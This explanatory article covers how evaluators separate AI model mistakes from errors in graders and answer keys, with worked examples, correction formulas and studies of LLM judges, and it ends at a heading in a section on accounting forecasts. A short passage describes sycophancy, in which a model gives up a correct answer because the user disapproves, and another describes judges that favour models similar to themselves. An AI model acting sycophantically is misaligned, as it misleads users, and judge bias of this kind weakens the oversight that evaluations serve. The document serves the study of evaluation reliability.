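# Telling Model Errors from Errors in the Labels Used to Grade Them

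## Why a low score can come from the model, the grader or the answer key

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, governments and customers use the scores to compare models and find out what a model gets wrong. Most evaluations compare each of the model's answers with a *reference label*, the answer treated as correct. A full set of reference labels is an *answer key*. When an answer is marked as not matching its label, the model may have made a mistake, the label may be wrong, or the grader may have misjudged the match. People usually assume the model was wrong, and often it was, but they can't tell from the score alone.

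### How answers become a score

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, describes the usual routine. An evaluator chooses the test questions, fixes the prompt wording and model settings, and sends each question to the model, preferably several times because its answers can vary between tries. Every answer then goes to a *grader*, which may be a person, a program or another language model. Multiple-choice questions need only a program that compares letters. Open-ended questions often need a rubric, a written scale that states what an answer must contain to earn each level. Evaluators call a language model that grades answers an "LLM-as-a-judge", and NAAIMES advises them to check its grades against human ones on a representative sample.

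In the simplest case, the grader marks each answer 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and the score is the average. If a model answers 100 questions four times each and the grader marks 300 of those answers correct, the model scores 75%. The other 100 answers each count as 0, whether the error came from the model, the grader or the answer key.

Reference labels come from several sources. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts physics benchmarks by whether their questions come from existing exercises and exams or were newly written by specialists. Models may have seen public exam questions during training, while few people besides the author can check the answer to a research-level question. For judgments of meaning or tone, researchers often use crowdsourced labels. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes a common method in which five people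 annotate each passage and a label is accepted if three of them choose it. In programming tasks, a set of software tests serves as the answer key. Code counts as correct if it passes, so a test that requires a detail missing from the task description will reject good code.

Models increasingly write the labels used to grade other models. The benchmark in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) has 54 directories of test cases. Humans labeled 15 of them, and a model generated labels for the other 39, which humans calibrated. The paper acknowledges that it warns against this arrangement, but says the alternative was "having no benchmark at all". A high score on those 39 directories means agreement with another model.

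Even a carefully made label can measure something other than what a reader wants to know. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes labels that record whether an answer matches a supplied reference from labels that record whether the answer is true. The two kinds of label agree only when the reference is true and complete.

### Three kinds of error

Ansari and colleagues, who had physicists review answers that the original graders had rejected, divide the apparent errors into three kinds.

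A *model error* occurs when the question is well posed, the reference label is right, and the model's answer is wrong. For example, one question about vacuum diagrams in quantum field theory asks for the sum of the symmetry factors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the factors 48, 16 and 128, but on all four attempts it added their reciprocals, 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128, instead of the factors themselves.

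A *grader error* occurs when the question and the label are sound but the grader misjudges the answer. In one question, three identical balls sit on a smooth table, touching one another, with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the question asks for the tension in the rope. The model answered P/(3√6), and the reference label is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), which equals the reference. The grading program gave the model's answer a score of zero because it scores how far one written expression is from another. Ansari and colleagues use the term only for right answers that a grader rejects, but here it also covers wrong answers that a grader accepts.

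A *reference error*, which Ansari and colleagues call a "benchmark error", occurs when the label is wrong or the question does not determine a single answer. One question about the apparent angles between stars asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), and its key gives −√2. No cosine exceeds 1, so neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, and neither can the answer. The key's algebra is right, but its last line contains an arithmetic mistake, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. Another question asks for an electron's time of flight and offers 330, 66 or 33 nanoseconds, without giving a distance, a speed or any other figure needed to calculate it. The key is 33. The model replied that the information given was not enough to determine the answer, which is correct, but it received no credit.

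The physicists checked the question and the label before looking at the model's answer. If either was defective, they recorded a reference error and did not assess the answer. A reference error therefore means only that the item can't count as evidence against the model. The model's answer may also have been wrong.

Some errors are harder to classify. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (Hu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics problem with a sound human solution that ends in the correct answer, 6. The software that built the answer key was meant to extract the final boxed number but took a 12 from inside the last expression, so the label is wrong. By the definitions above, this is a reference error, though fixing it would start with the software rather than the mathematics.

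### Random and systematic label error

How much harm wrong labels do depends on whether they lean in a consistent direction. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement and write the label that annotator *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

Y = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where μⱼ is the true label and the other three terms are sources of error. The term βⱼ belongs to the item: "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves it open whether the bird or the cage does the talking, and careful readers may all stumble on it. The term ρᵢ belongs to the annotator. Someone without medical knowledge may reject a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures every time it comes up. The last term, σᵢⱼₜ, is passing noise, as when a tired annotator calls the same easy statement about Venus true in one session and false in the next.

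Repeated labelling reduces random error because independent mistakes tend to cancel. Suppose five people answer a yes-or-no question and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. At least three of them will be wrong only about 6% of the time, so a majority vote cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%, and more voters would cut it further. But if the question's wording leads all five to the same mistake, their vote will be unanimous and wrong, and adding fifty annotators who read it the same way would only make the wrong label look more certain. Annotators' personal leanings cancel if they lean different ways, but persist if the whole pool leans the same way. *Systematic label error* is label error that leans in a predictable direction, so more data does not average it out.

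*No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) makes the same distinction for data that software collects from scientific papers. If a single figure is misread, correct values from independent sources will outnumber it. But if every paper misreads a unit in the same way, or a wrong value spreads through a chain of citations, the error can become the majority, and no purely statistical method can then separate it from the truth. Someone has to trace where the figures came from or check them against physics.

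Collecting more labels per question makes each question's label more accurate, but adding more questions with one unreliable label each only makes the score steadier. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and a random tenth of the labels in the answer key are flipped. The model matches the key on nine-tenths of the questions it gets right and one-tenth of those it gets wrong, which comes to 81% plus 1%, or 82%. A larger test brings the measured score closer to 82%, not to 90%; *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes this point about accuracy under uniformly random label flips. This error is fairly harmless because anyone who knows the flip rate can work back to 90%, and according to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), random flips don't change the expected ranking of competing classifiers. Neither can be relied on when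 the label errors are systematic.

Graders also have both kinds of error. A language model acting as judge can give the same answer different scores on different runs. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) splits the judge's error into an average over runs and a fluctuation around that average. Averaging over more runs reduces the fluctuation but not the average error. A fixed program, such as the one in the rope problem, doesn't fluctuate and would give P/(3√6) a zero every time.

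### Undeserved blame and undeserved credit

Most complaints about bad labels are about correct answers being marked wrong, but the same label can also cause a wrong answer to be marked correct. Hu and colleagues give an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Vince staples 30 reports every 15 minutes from 8:00 AM until 11:00 PM; how many does he staple? Fifteen hours contain 60 quarter-hours, so the answer is 1,800. Whoever wrote the answer key read 11 PM as 11 AM, counted three hours, and wrote 360.

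| | Grader marks it correct | Grader marks it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is truly correct** | Deserved credit (impossible here) | Undeserved blame: 1,800 |
| **Answer is truly incorrect** | Undeserved credit: 360 | Deserved blame: any other number |

Three of the larger models that Hu and colleagues tested answered 1,800 every time and scored 0% on this item. A much smaller model answered 360 in 19 of 20 tries and scored 95%, so the answer key ranked the models in the wrong order.

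Errors in an answer key can change model rankings when some models share the key's mistake and others don't. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026), whose reference answers a language model wrote, gives a common defence of imperfect keys, that systematic errors "affect all models equally" and so leave the rankings intact. This would hold if all models gave the same answers to the faulty items. The paper does check for items on which small models outscore large ones, but that check only works if small models are more likely to make the key's mistake. In *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026), the reference answer for one task had been an erroneous value from a paper. Twelve models that gave the correct value scored about 50%, while the two that matched the error got full marks.

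Undeserved credit is harder to notice than an undeserved penalty, because people reread questions when a strong model scores surprisingly low, but rarely when an answer is marked correct.

### Sycophancy and calibration

Two kinds of misbehaviour that matter a good deal to AI safety are especially easy to confuse with faults in the labels.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user for reasons other than evidence. A model is sycophantic if it gives up a correct answer because the user disapproves, but not if it gives up a wrong answer because the user has pointed out the mistake. Telling these cases apart normally requires a label for who was right, which is why *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a test in which annotators mark whether each user claim is valid. If the label is wrong, a model will appear sycophantic when it accepts a sound correction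 and open-minded when it gives in to a false claim.

Not every test needs an answer key. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests. The first counts how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, so it needs a key. The second counts how often the model's stated opinion matches the user's on contested questions in politics or philosophy, where no key exists. The third scores advice for excessive validation of the user. Yang, Zehr and colleagues write that it "needs no ground-truth answer", although part of it compares the model's moral verdicts with those of an online community. All three tests still need a grader. Some researchers avoid correctness labels by comparing a model with itself. For example, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) measures how far a model's agreement moves when the prompt leans one way and then the other.

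*Calibration* is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. *CALIBER* (2026) defines a calibrated model as one whose answers at confidence *p* are correct with probability *p*, so about ninety of a hundred answers given at 90% confidence should be right. A model whose confidence exceeds its accuracy is overconfident. Accuracy is measured against the answer key, so a diagnosis of overconfidence depends on the key being right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) found a trivia key that credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, when he won eight. A model that answers "eight" with 95% confidence is then recorded as confidently wrong, and its score looks the same as that of a model that really is overconfident. A bad label can also hide overconfidence if the model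 confidently makes the same mistake as the key.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method settles whether an error comes from the model, the grader or the answer key. Statistical theory shows what an evaluator can infer from imperfect labels, and under what assumptions about the errors. Accounting researchers faced the same problem decades ago, when they disputed whether analysts' forecasts were biased or whether the reported earnings used to judge them were. Their dispute shows how the shape of the data can be mistaken for bias in a forecaster. Expert re-grading can trace individual errors to their source, but it is expensive, and experts who review only the answers marked wrong will miss wrong answers that were marked right. Statistical searches cover far more items, but a person must check the possible errors they flag. Audits of truthfulness and preference datasets, together with experiments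 on human graders, can reveal whether the labels favour certain kinds of answers, such as confident or agreeable ones. Controlled tests change one feature of a prompt, such as the user's stated opinion, and keep the question and its label fixed, so any change in the answers must come from the model's response to that feature. These tests can show that a user's opinion changes a model's answers, but showing that the answers got worse still requires a sound label. Calibration studies can show how much apparent overconfidence remains after the labels are corrected.

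## What theory says can be inferred from imperfect labels

If a grader marks 69% of a model's answers correct, the model's true accuracy may be higher or lower. The score depends on how often the model is right, how often the grader accepts a right answer, and how often it accepts a wrong one, and a single percentage can't determine all three. Statisticians have known for decades what extra information can determine them, largely because doctors face the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an old one that also makes mistakes.

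### The score equation

Let θ be the model's true accuracy. A grader's *sensitivity*, s, is the share of truly correct answers that it marks correct. Its *false-positive rate*, a, is the share of truly incorrect answers that it marks correct. A fraction θ of the answers are correct and the grader accepts a share s of them; the other 1 − θ are incorrect and it accepts a share a of those. The expected score r is the sum:

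r = sθ + a(1 − θ)

Subtracting a from both sides gives r − a = (s − a)θ, so

θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this equation to language models. Epidemiologists were using it in the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the earlier yes-or-no test with a random tenth of its labels flipped, s = 0.90 and a = 0.10. The equation converts the score of 82% back to 0.72/0.80, or 90%.

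In this equation, "the grader" means everything used to mark an answer, including the answer key. A program that compares letters perfectly but uses a faulty key will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones, as would a careless person with a perfect key. So an evaluator can't tell from s and a whether to fix the key or the way answers are compared with it.

An evaluator who doesn't know s and a is much worse off. Here are two explanations of the same 69%, for 100 answers:

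| | Weaker model, better grader | Stronger model, stricter grader |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy θ | 70% | 91% |
| Sensitivity s | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False-positive rate a | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right answers marked correct | 63 | 68 |
| Wrong answers marked correct | 6 | 1 |
| Right answers marked wrong | 7 | 23 |
| Wrong answers marked wrong | 24 | 8 |
| **Score** | **69** | **69** |

Both graders reject 31 of 100 answers, but 24 of those rejections are real model errors for the weaker model and only 8 are for the stronger one. The score alone therefore doesn't show how many rejections are the model's errors and how many are the grader's. If the grader's error rates are unknown, a score of 69% is consistent with any accuracy from 0 to 100%, no matter how many questions are added. A model that is always right scores 69% if the grader's sensitivity is 0.69, and a model that is always wrong gets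 the same score if the grader's false-positive rate is 0.69.

The weaker model's score is only a point away from its true accuracy, although the grader misjudged 13 of its 100 answers, because the seven correct answers it rejected nearly cancelled out the six wrong answers it accepted. These errors would not balance as closely for a much stronger or much weaker model. The same grader would give a 95% accurate model a score of 86.5% and a 30% accurate model a score of 41%. As long as s and a are the same for every model, the differences between models shrink to s − a (here 0.7) of their true size, and the ranking stays the same.

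The correction divides by the gap s − a, so the smaller the gap, the more it magnifies errors in the score. An error of one percentage point in the score becomes 1.4 points in the estimated accuracy when the gap is 0.7, and 5 points when it is 0.2. If the gap is zero, the grader accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the score gives no information about the model's accuracy.

People usually report how often a grader agrees with the truth, and that figure can hide a small gap. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate when judging GPT-5.5's answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. But GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been about 81% accurate.

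A grader's s and a can also change. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge whose prompt contained sample verdicts, on two sets of questions about videos. When the samples leaned toward acceptance, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than that of human raters. When they leaned equally toward rejection, its acceptance rate was close to the human rate. Error rates measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

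But even rough limits on the rates help. If an evaluator is confident that s lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and a between 0.10 and 0.20, a score of 69% implies a true accuracy between 65% and 79%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly includes a judge's two error rates in the estimate, and allows them to vary between regions of the model's output.

### Correcting a score with trusted labels

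The most direct remedy is to have experts determine which answers in a random sample are correct. The evaluator can then estimate s from the answers the experts judged correct and a from those they judged incorrect, and put both into the equation. The sample must include both answers the grader accepted and answers it rejected.

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, estimates the grader's average error directly, without s and a. Suppose a judge accepts 69% of 10,000 answers, and experts check a further 200 drawn from the same source. The experts find 184 of the 200 correct, or 92%, while the judge accepts 142, or 71%. The judge is 21 points too strict, so the corrected estimate is 69 + 21 = 90%. This is lower than the experts' 92% because the judge accepted a larger share of the 200 answers than of the 10,000, which suggests that the 200 were slightly better.

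Estimating a model's accuracy from a sample of checked answers depends mainly on the sample being random. Suppose experts check 200 of 8,000 answers and find 160 correct. If they chose the 200 at random, the evaluator can estimate the model's accuracy at about 80%. If the evaluator assumes nothing about how they chose, the other 7,800 answers could all be wrong or all be right, so the accuracy could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%.

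An evaluator can improve on plain random sampling by first dividing the answers into groups. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 MMLU-Pro questions by the model's stated confidence and simulated audits of 200 answers. Sampling each group in proportion to its size gave a typical error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with roughly 2.8 for a plain random sample of the same size. Taking equal numbers from every group gave 4.6, because most answers fell into a few large groups that the audit undersampled. The stated confidence could be inaccurate, as long as it separated answers that were more likely to be right from those that were less likely.

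All this assumes that the trusted labels are correct. The score equation also applies to experts. An expert who accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones will score a 90% accurate model at 86.5%, and checking more answers won't correct the error. A judge tuned to match that expert will reproduce it. Choi and colleagues conclude that if nobody knows how reliable the human labels are, one label per answer generally isn't enough to determine the model's accuracy. Determining it also takes repeated labels, a process for resolving disagreements, or further assumptions.

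Trusted information can also be weaker than a full answer. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what the patient has. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that such exclusions are enough to estimate accuracy on multiple-choice questions. For each question, the evaluator picks one of the K options at random and asks a specialist in that option whether it is right. Among the questions where the specialist says no, let q be the share on which the model avoided the excluded option. The estimated accuracy is then (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 90%, the estimate is 70%. Exclusions carry less information than answers, so in this example the evaluator needs nearly four of them to replace one ordinary label. The estimate also assumes that the specialists' exclusions are correct.

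Comparisons between answers raise a similar difficulty. Many evaluations have a judge pick the better of two answers and then fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a quality score and makes its chance of winning depend on the difference between the two scores. If long answers tend to win, they may be better, or the judge may favour length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding a term for length to the model isn't enough by itself to estimate the judge's bias from the data. If the quality of every long answer goes up by a point and the judge's bonus for length goes down by a point, every predicted result stays the same. The paper confirmed this on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where multiplying the number of comparisons by 26 added no information about how much of the long answers' advantage came from quality and how much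 from bias.

In such a case, the "debiased quality" that the software reports comes from an assumption that quality and length are unrelated. The correction helps when that is roughly true, but removes real quality when longer answers are better. Xu and colleagues offer two ways to address this. An evaluator can use a few trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the ranking. With ten or more labels, their check approved no harmful corrections in 6,000 decisions. The evaluator can also show the judge the same content in a short and a long form, so that any preference must come from the form.

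### How many expert labels a judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge often can't replace most of the expensive expert labels an evaluation needs. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. With the judge's help, n expert labels can give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) expert labels alone, for any correction method that is right on average and uses a plain random sample. The paper also shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of expert labels needed, however many answers it marks.

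If the model is right 95% of the time and the judge's marks are right 94% of the time, the judge's mistakes outnumber the model errors that the evaluator wants to count.

Developers are usually in this position when they release a model better than any existing judge. Dorner and colleagues tried it with real models on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. With yes-or-no verdicts, the saving was below a factor of two, often far below, except when the best models of the day judged a much weaker one.

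Choi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 2026 models. Eight models judged one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, and only six of the 56 pairs needed fewer human labels than having humans directly audit a random sample of answers. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging the small Llama-3.1-8B, needed about 30% fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 judging GPT-5.5 would have needed four times as many labels as the direct audit. On a benchmark with images, no pair reduced the number of labels. These figures exclude the effort of finding enough wrong answers to measure the false-positive rate, so the real reductions would be smaller. The judges also weren't shown the correct answer, and a judge that has a sound reference label has an easier task.

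The theorem doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as with a completed sudoku, or where the judge is clearly better than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict also helps somewhat.

Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of answers can still score a model up to 5 points too high or too low, because all of its mistakes might go in one direction. The judge might overrate one model and underrate another, so without further assumptions two models must differ by more than 10 points before the evaluator can be sure of their order, and leading models often differ by only one or two.

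The order of the models can even reverse. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the evaluator uses its answers as the key. Model A gets those 80 right and 10 more. It scores 90%, because it matches the key on the 80 questions that it and the judge both got right and the 10 that they both got wrong. Model B gets all 100 right but scores only 80%, because it loses a point on each of the 20 questions the judge got wrong.

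### Learning graders' error rates from their disagreements

Several imperfect graders can sometimes replace trusted labels when trusted labels are unavailable. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) works out the smallest case, with two tests, by comparing the number of unknowns with the number of independent frequencies in the data.

Two graders who mark the same answers can both accept, both reject, or disagree in either direction. The shares of these four outcomes add up to 1, so only three are independent, but there are five unknowns, the model's accuracy and each grader's s and a. If the same graders mark a second group of answers with a different true accuracy, perhaps from another model, and their error rates stay the same, this adds three independent shares and only one unknown, the second group's accuracy. The six shares can then determine the six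 unknowns.

Hui and Walter demonstrated the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. They used results from 555 people in a school district in the southern United States, where the disease was rare, and 1,322 people from a study at a sanatorium in Missouri. Without knowing who was ill, they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 72% of the second had the disease, that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases, and that the Tine test missed 3.1%. In an earlier study of 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% of cases and the Tine test missed 3.3%.

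The equations have a second solution that fits equally well. It treats every ill person as healthy and every healthy person as ill, and swaps s with a for both tests. Ruling it out requires the mild assumption that the tests are better than chance, which has to come from outside the data.

The other assumptions are more demanding. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005), a veterinary medicine paper, lists them: there must be two or more populations, each test must have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in all of them, and the tests must make their mistakes independently once the truth is fixed, which is called *conditional independence*. For example, if two graders examine the same wrong answer, learning that one accepted it must not change the chance that the other did. Hui and Walter thought this reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their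 own example doesn't meet that standard very well, because both tests look for a skin reaction.

With three or more graders, one group of answers is enough. Three graders can produce eight patterns of marks, which provide seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had proposed a general method the year before for patient records whose true entries nobody knew. It handles any number of categories by giving each grader a table of errors: for each true label, how often the grader reports each possible label. Toloka's documentation for its *DawidSkene* program, which combines labels from crowd workers, describes the two calculations that the method alternates between. In full, it goes like this:

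1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guess as the truth, count how often each grader departs from it, and fill in the error tables. Count also how common each true label is.
3. Use those tables to recalculate the probability of each possible true label for every item, giving more weight to graders who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

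The third step can produce a result that differs from the majority vote. Suppose the current estimates are that 70% of answers are correct, that grader A has s = 0.95 and a = 0.05, and that graders B and C each have s = 0.70 and a = 0.40. A labels one answer "correct", while B and C label it "incorrect". The probability that an answer is correct and receives these labels is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30, or about 0.060. The probability that it is incorrect and receives them is 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.60, or about 0.005. Given these labels, the probability that the answer is correct is 0.060/(0.060 + 0.005), or about 92%. The next time step 2 runs, it counts this item as 0.92 of a correct answer and 0.08 of an incorrect one.

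It may seem odd that graders' reliability could emerge from their marks alone. It does so because, under conditional independence, the only thing that makes two graders' marks rise and fall together is the truth. For yes-or-no marks, the covariance between graders i and j (how far they agree beyond what their acceptance rates would produce by chance) is

θ(1 − θ)(sᵢ − aᵢ)(sⱼ − aⱼ)

Three graders give three such equations, which can be solved for how well each grader tracks the truth. If something other than the truth also makes their marks move together, the method will wrongly count it as accuracy.

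### When the mistakes are shared

For example, suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Judges A and B each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20%, and they always give the same mark. Judge C is more accurate, with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and its errors are independent of theirs.

A and B both accept 560 right answers and 60 wrong ones, 620 in all. C accepts 510 of those 620, and 150 of the 380 that A and B reject. Fitting the independence model to these marks gives the following:

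| | True value | Value from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 70% | 62% |
| A and B: sensitivity | 80% | 100% |
| A and B: false-positive rate | 20% | 0% |
| C: sensitivity | 90% | 82% |
| C: false-positive rate | 10% | 39% |

The estimates make the two worse judges look perfect and the best judge look poor. The fit also reproduces every observed pattern of marks exactly, so the evaluator cannot detect the error from the data. Real judges rarely agree this completely, but partial dependence biases the estimates in the same direction. Medical statisticians studied this problem long before anyone used language models as judges. Torrance's thesis, *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (1994), examines how dependent errors affect these methods.

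Graders can share mistakes for several reasons. An ambiguous question may mislead all of them, and Chew and colleagues write this item-level error as βⱼ. Item response models, which give each question its own difficulty, deal with part of this. Language models may have learned the same falsehood from the same training data. And if every judge compares answers with the same reference label, a mistake in the label will make them all wrong, so their unanimous rejection of an answer that contradicts the label is no evidence that the label is right.

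A grader can also share mistakes with the model it is grading. Suppose the grader from the 69% example, with s = 0.90 and a = 0.20, grades a model that is 70% accurate. If the grader shares many of the model's errors, it might accept 60% of the model's wrong answers instead of 20%, which raises the score from 69% to 81%. An evaluator who measured a = 0.20 on some other model and applies the correction will get 0.61/0.70, or 87%. This is further from the true 70% than the uncorrected score, because the correction used an error rate from a different model.

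Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this pattern in real judges. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are, and raw agreement won't do, because accurate models agree a lot by being right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. An existing measure, error consistency, asks how much of the remaining room for agreement a pair fills:

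k = (observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

If the two models match on 94% of questions, k is 0.12/0.18, or about 0.67. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probabilities a model gives each option.

They then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more like itself. The relation held after they controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On the multiple-choice version, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

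Using a judge from a different company may not help much. Goel and colleagues found that, among 130 models on a public leaderboard, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different developers had built them.

These results are correlations, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The study also counts any disagreement with the benchmark's key as a mistake. If a label is wrong and two strong models both give the right answer, they count as making the same mistake. Some of the growing similarity among capable models could therefore come from errors in the key, but how much is hard to estimate without checking the questions on which the models agree.

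### Preferences and biases

Some labels record what a person prefers rather than what is true. Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, assuming the choices reveal what people want. But people also make systematic mistakes when they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether an observer could separate a person's preferences from their biases by watching what they do.

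A person can be modelled with a *reward function* R, which specifies how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The observer sees only the policy π, which describes what the person does in every situation, and looks for pairs (p, R) that satisfy p(R) = π.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to π. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the rewards are. So behaviour alone rules out no preferences. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching for longer won't help.

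Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this doesn't rescue the observer. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Consider an annotator who always picks the more flattering of two answers. Three very short explanations fit:

- The annotator values flattery and chooses perfectly.
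- The annotator hates flattery and always chooses the opposite of what they want.
- The annotator wants nothing at all and just picks flattering answers.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that explanations of these three kinds are always within a fixed margin of the simplest available, for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also prove that if a planner and reward function fit the behaviour, reversing both gives an explanation of about the same complexity, so simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

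Most people would prefer a fourth explanation, that the annotator wants good answers but is swayed by flattery. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that sensible explanations like this are more complex than the three degenerate ones, because they must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. They label this part of their argument a conjecture.

One objection is that the argument proves too much, since the same reasoning might show that simplicity can't help physicists separate the laws of nature from the universe's starting conditions. This objection challenges the results about simplicity but not the first theorem, which doesn't rely on simplicity.

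Armstrong and Mindermann accept the more practical reply that an observer needs only modest assumptions from outside the data. People constantly judge one another to be acting irrationally, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to suggest that people share assumptions they didn't get from observation. For annotators, one such assumption might be that choices made after checking the facts reflect their wishes better than hurried ones. The careful choices could then serve as a trusted subset, and the difference between them and the hurried choices would measure the bias.

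A known bias can help an observer infer what a person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which someone can move toward either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their movement doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist heads for the preferred reward despite the risk, so an observer who knows the person is an optimist can infer the preference from the direction they move.

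## How accounting research tried to separate biased forecasts from biased earnings

Stock analysts forecast a company's earnings per share for the coming quarter. When the company reports its results, researchers subtract the forecast from the reported figure to get the earnings surprise. If the surprises lean one way across thousands of companies, researchers tend to conclude that the analysts are biased. This comparison uses reported earnings as the reference label. In the early 2000s, some accounting researchers began to suspect that the bias was in the reported earnings instead, and more than twenty years later they are still arguing about how to measure earnings surprises.

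A company has more than one earnings figure. In the United States it must report earnings under generally accepted accounting principles, or *GAAP*. These earnings include nearly every gain and loss, such as the cost of closing a factory. Analysts usually care more about what the business will keep earning, so they often forecast *Street earnings*, which leave out items such as one-off charges. Data providers such as I/B/E/S and Zacks collect the forecasts, combine them into a consensus, and publish a Street figure for what the company actually earned. *Non-GAAP earnings* is a broader term for figures that leave out such items, including those that managers announce.

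### One forecast and two earnings figures

Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $1.00 a share. The company earns $1.02 before a $0.22 charge for closing a factory, and $0.80 after it. A forecast error is earnings minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too high.

| Earnings figure | Reported | Forecast | Forecast error | The analyst looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | $1.02 | $1.00 | +$0.02 | Slightly pessimistic |
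| GAAP | $0.80 | $1.00 | −$0.20 | Very optimistic |

The arithmetic is correct in either case. If the analyst was forecasting Street earnings, $0.80 measures a different quantity, and the 20-cent miss is not evidence of optimism. If the analyst was forecasting GAAP earnings and overlooked the charge, the miss is a real forecast error.

Researchers often find it hard to tell which earnings figure an analyst was forecasting. *Filling in the GAAPs in Individual Analysts' Street Earnings Forecasts* points out that some analysts forecast GAAP earnings and others non-GAAP earnings, even when the data provider labels all their forecasts "Street". Two analysts with the same expectations for a quarter may therefore publish forecasts of $1.02 and $0.80. Part of the spread between forecasts, which researchers normally treat as disagreement about a company's prospects, is disagreement about which figure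 to forecast. The study found that companies whose analysts mixed the two measures more went on to report lower GAAP earnings relative to the consensus, probably because the items left out of non-GAAP earnings are often losses that only some of the analysts had included.

### Optimistic, pessimistic or unbiased

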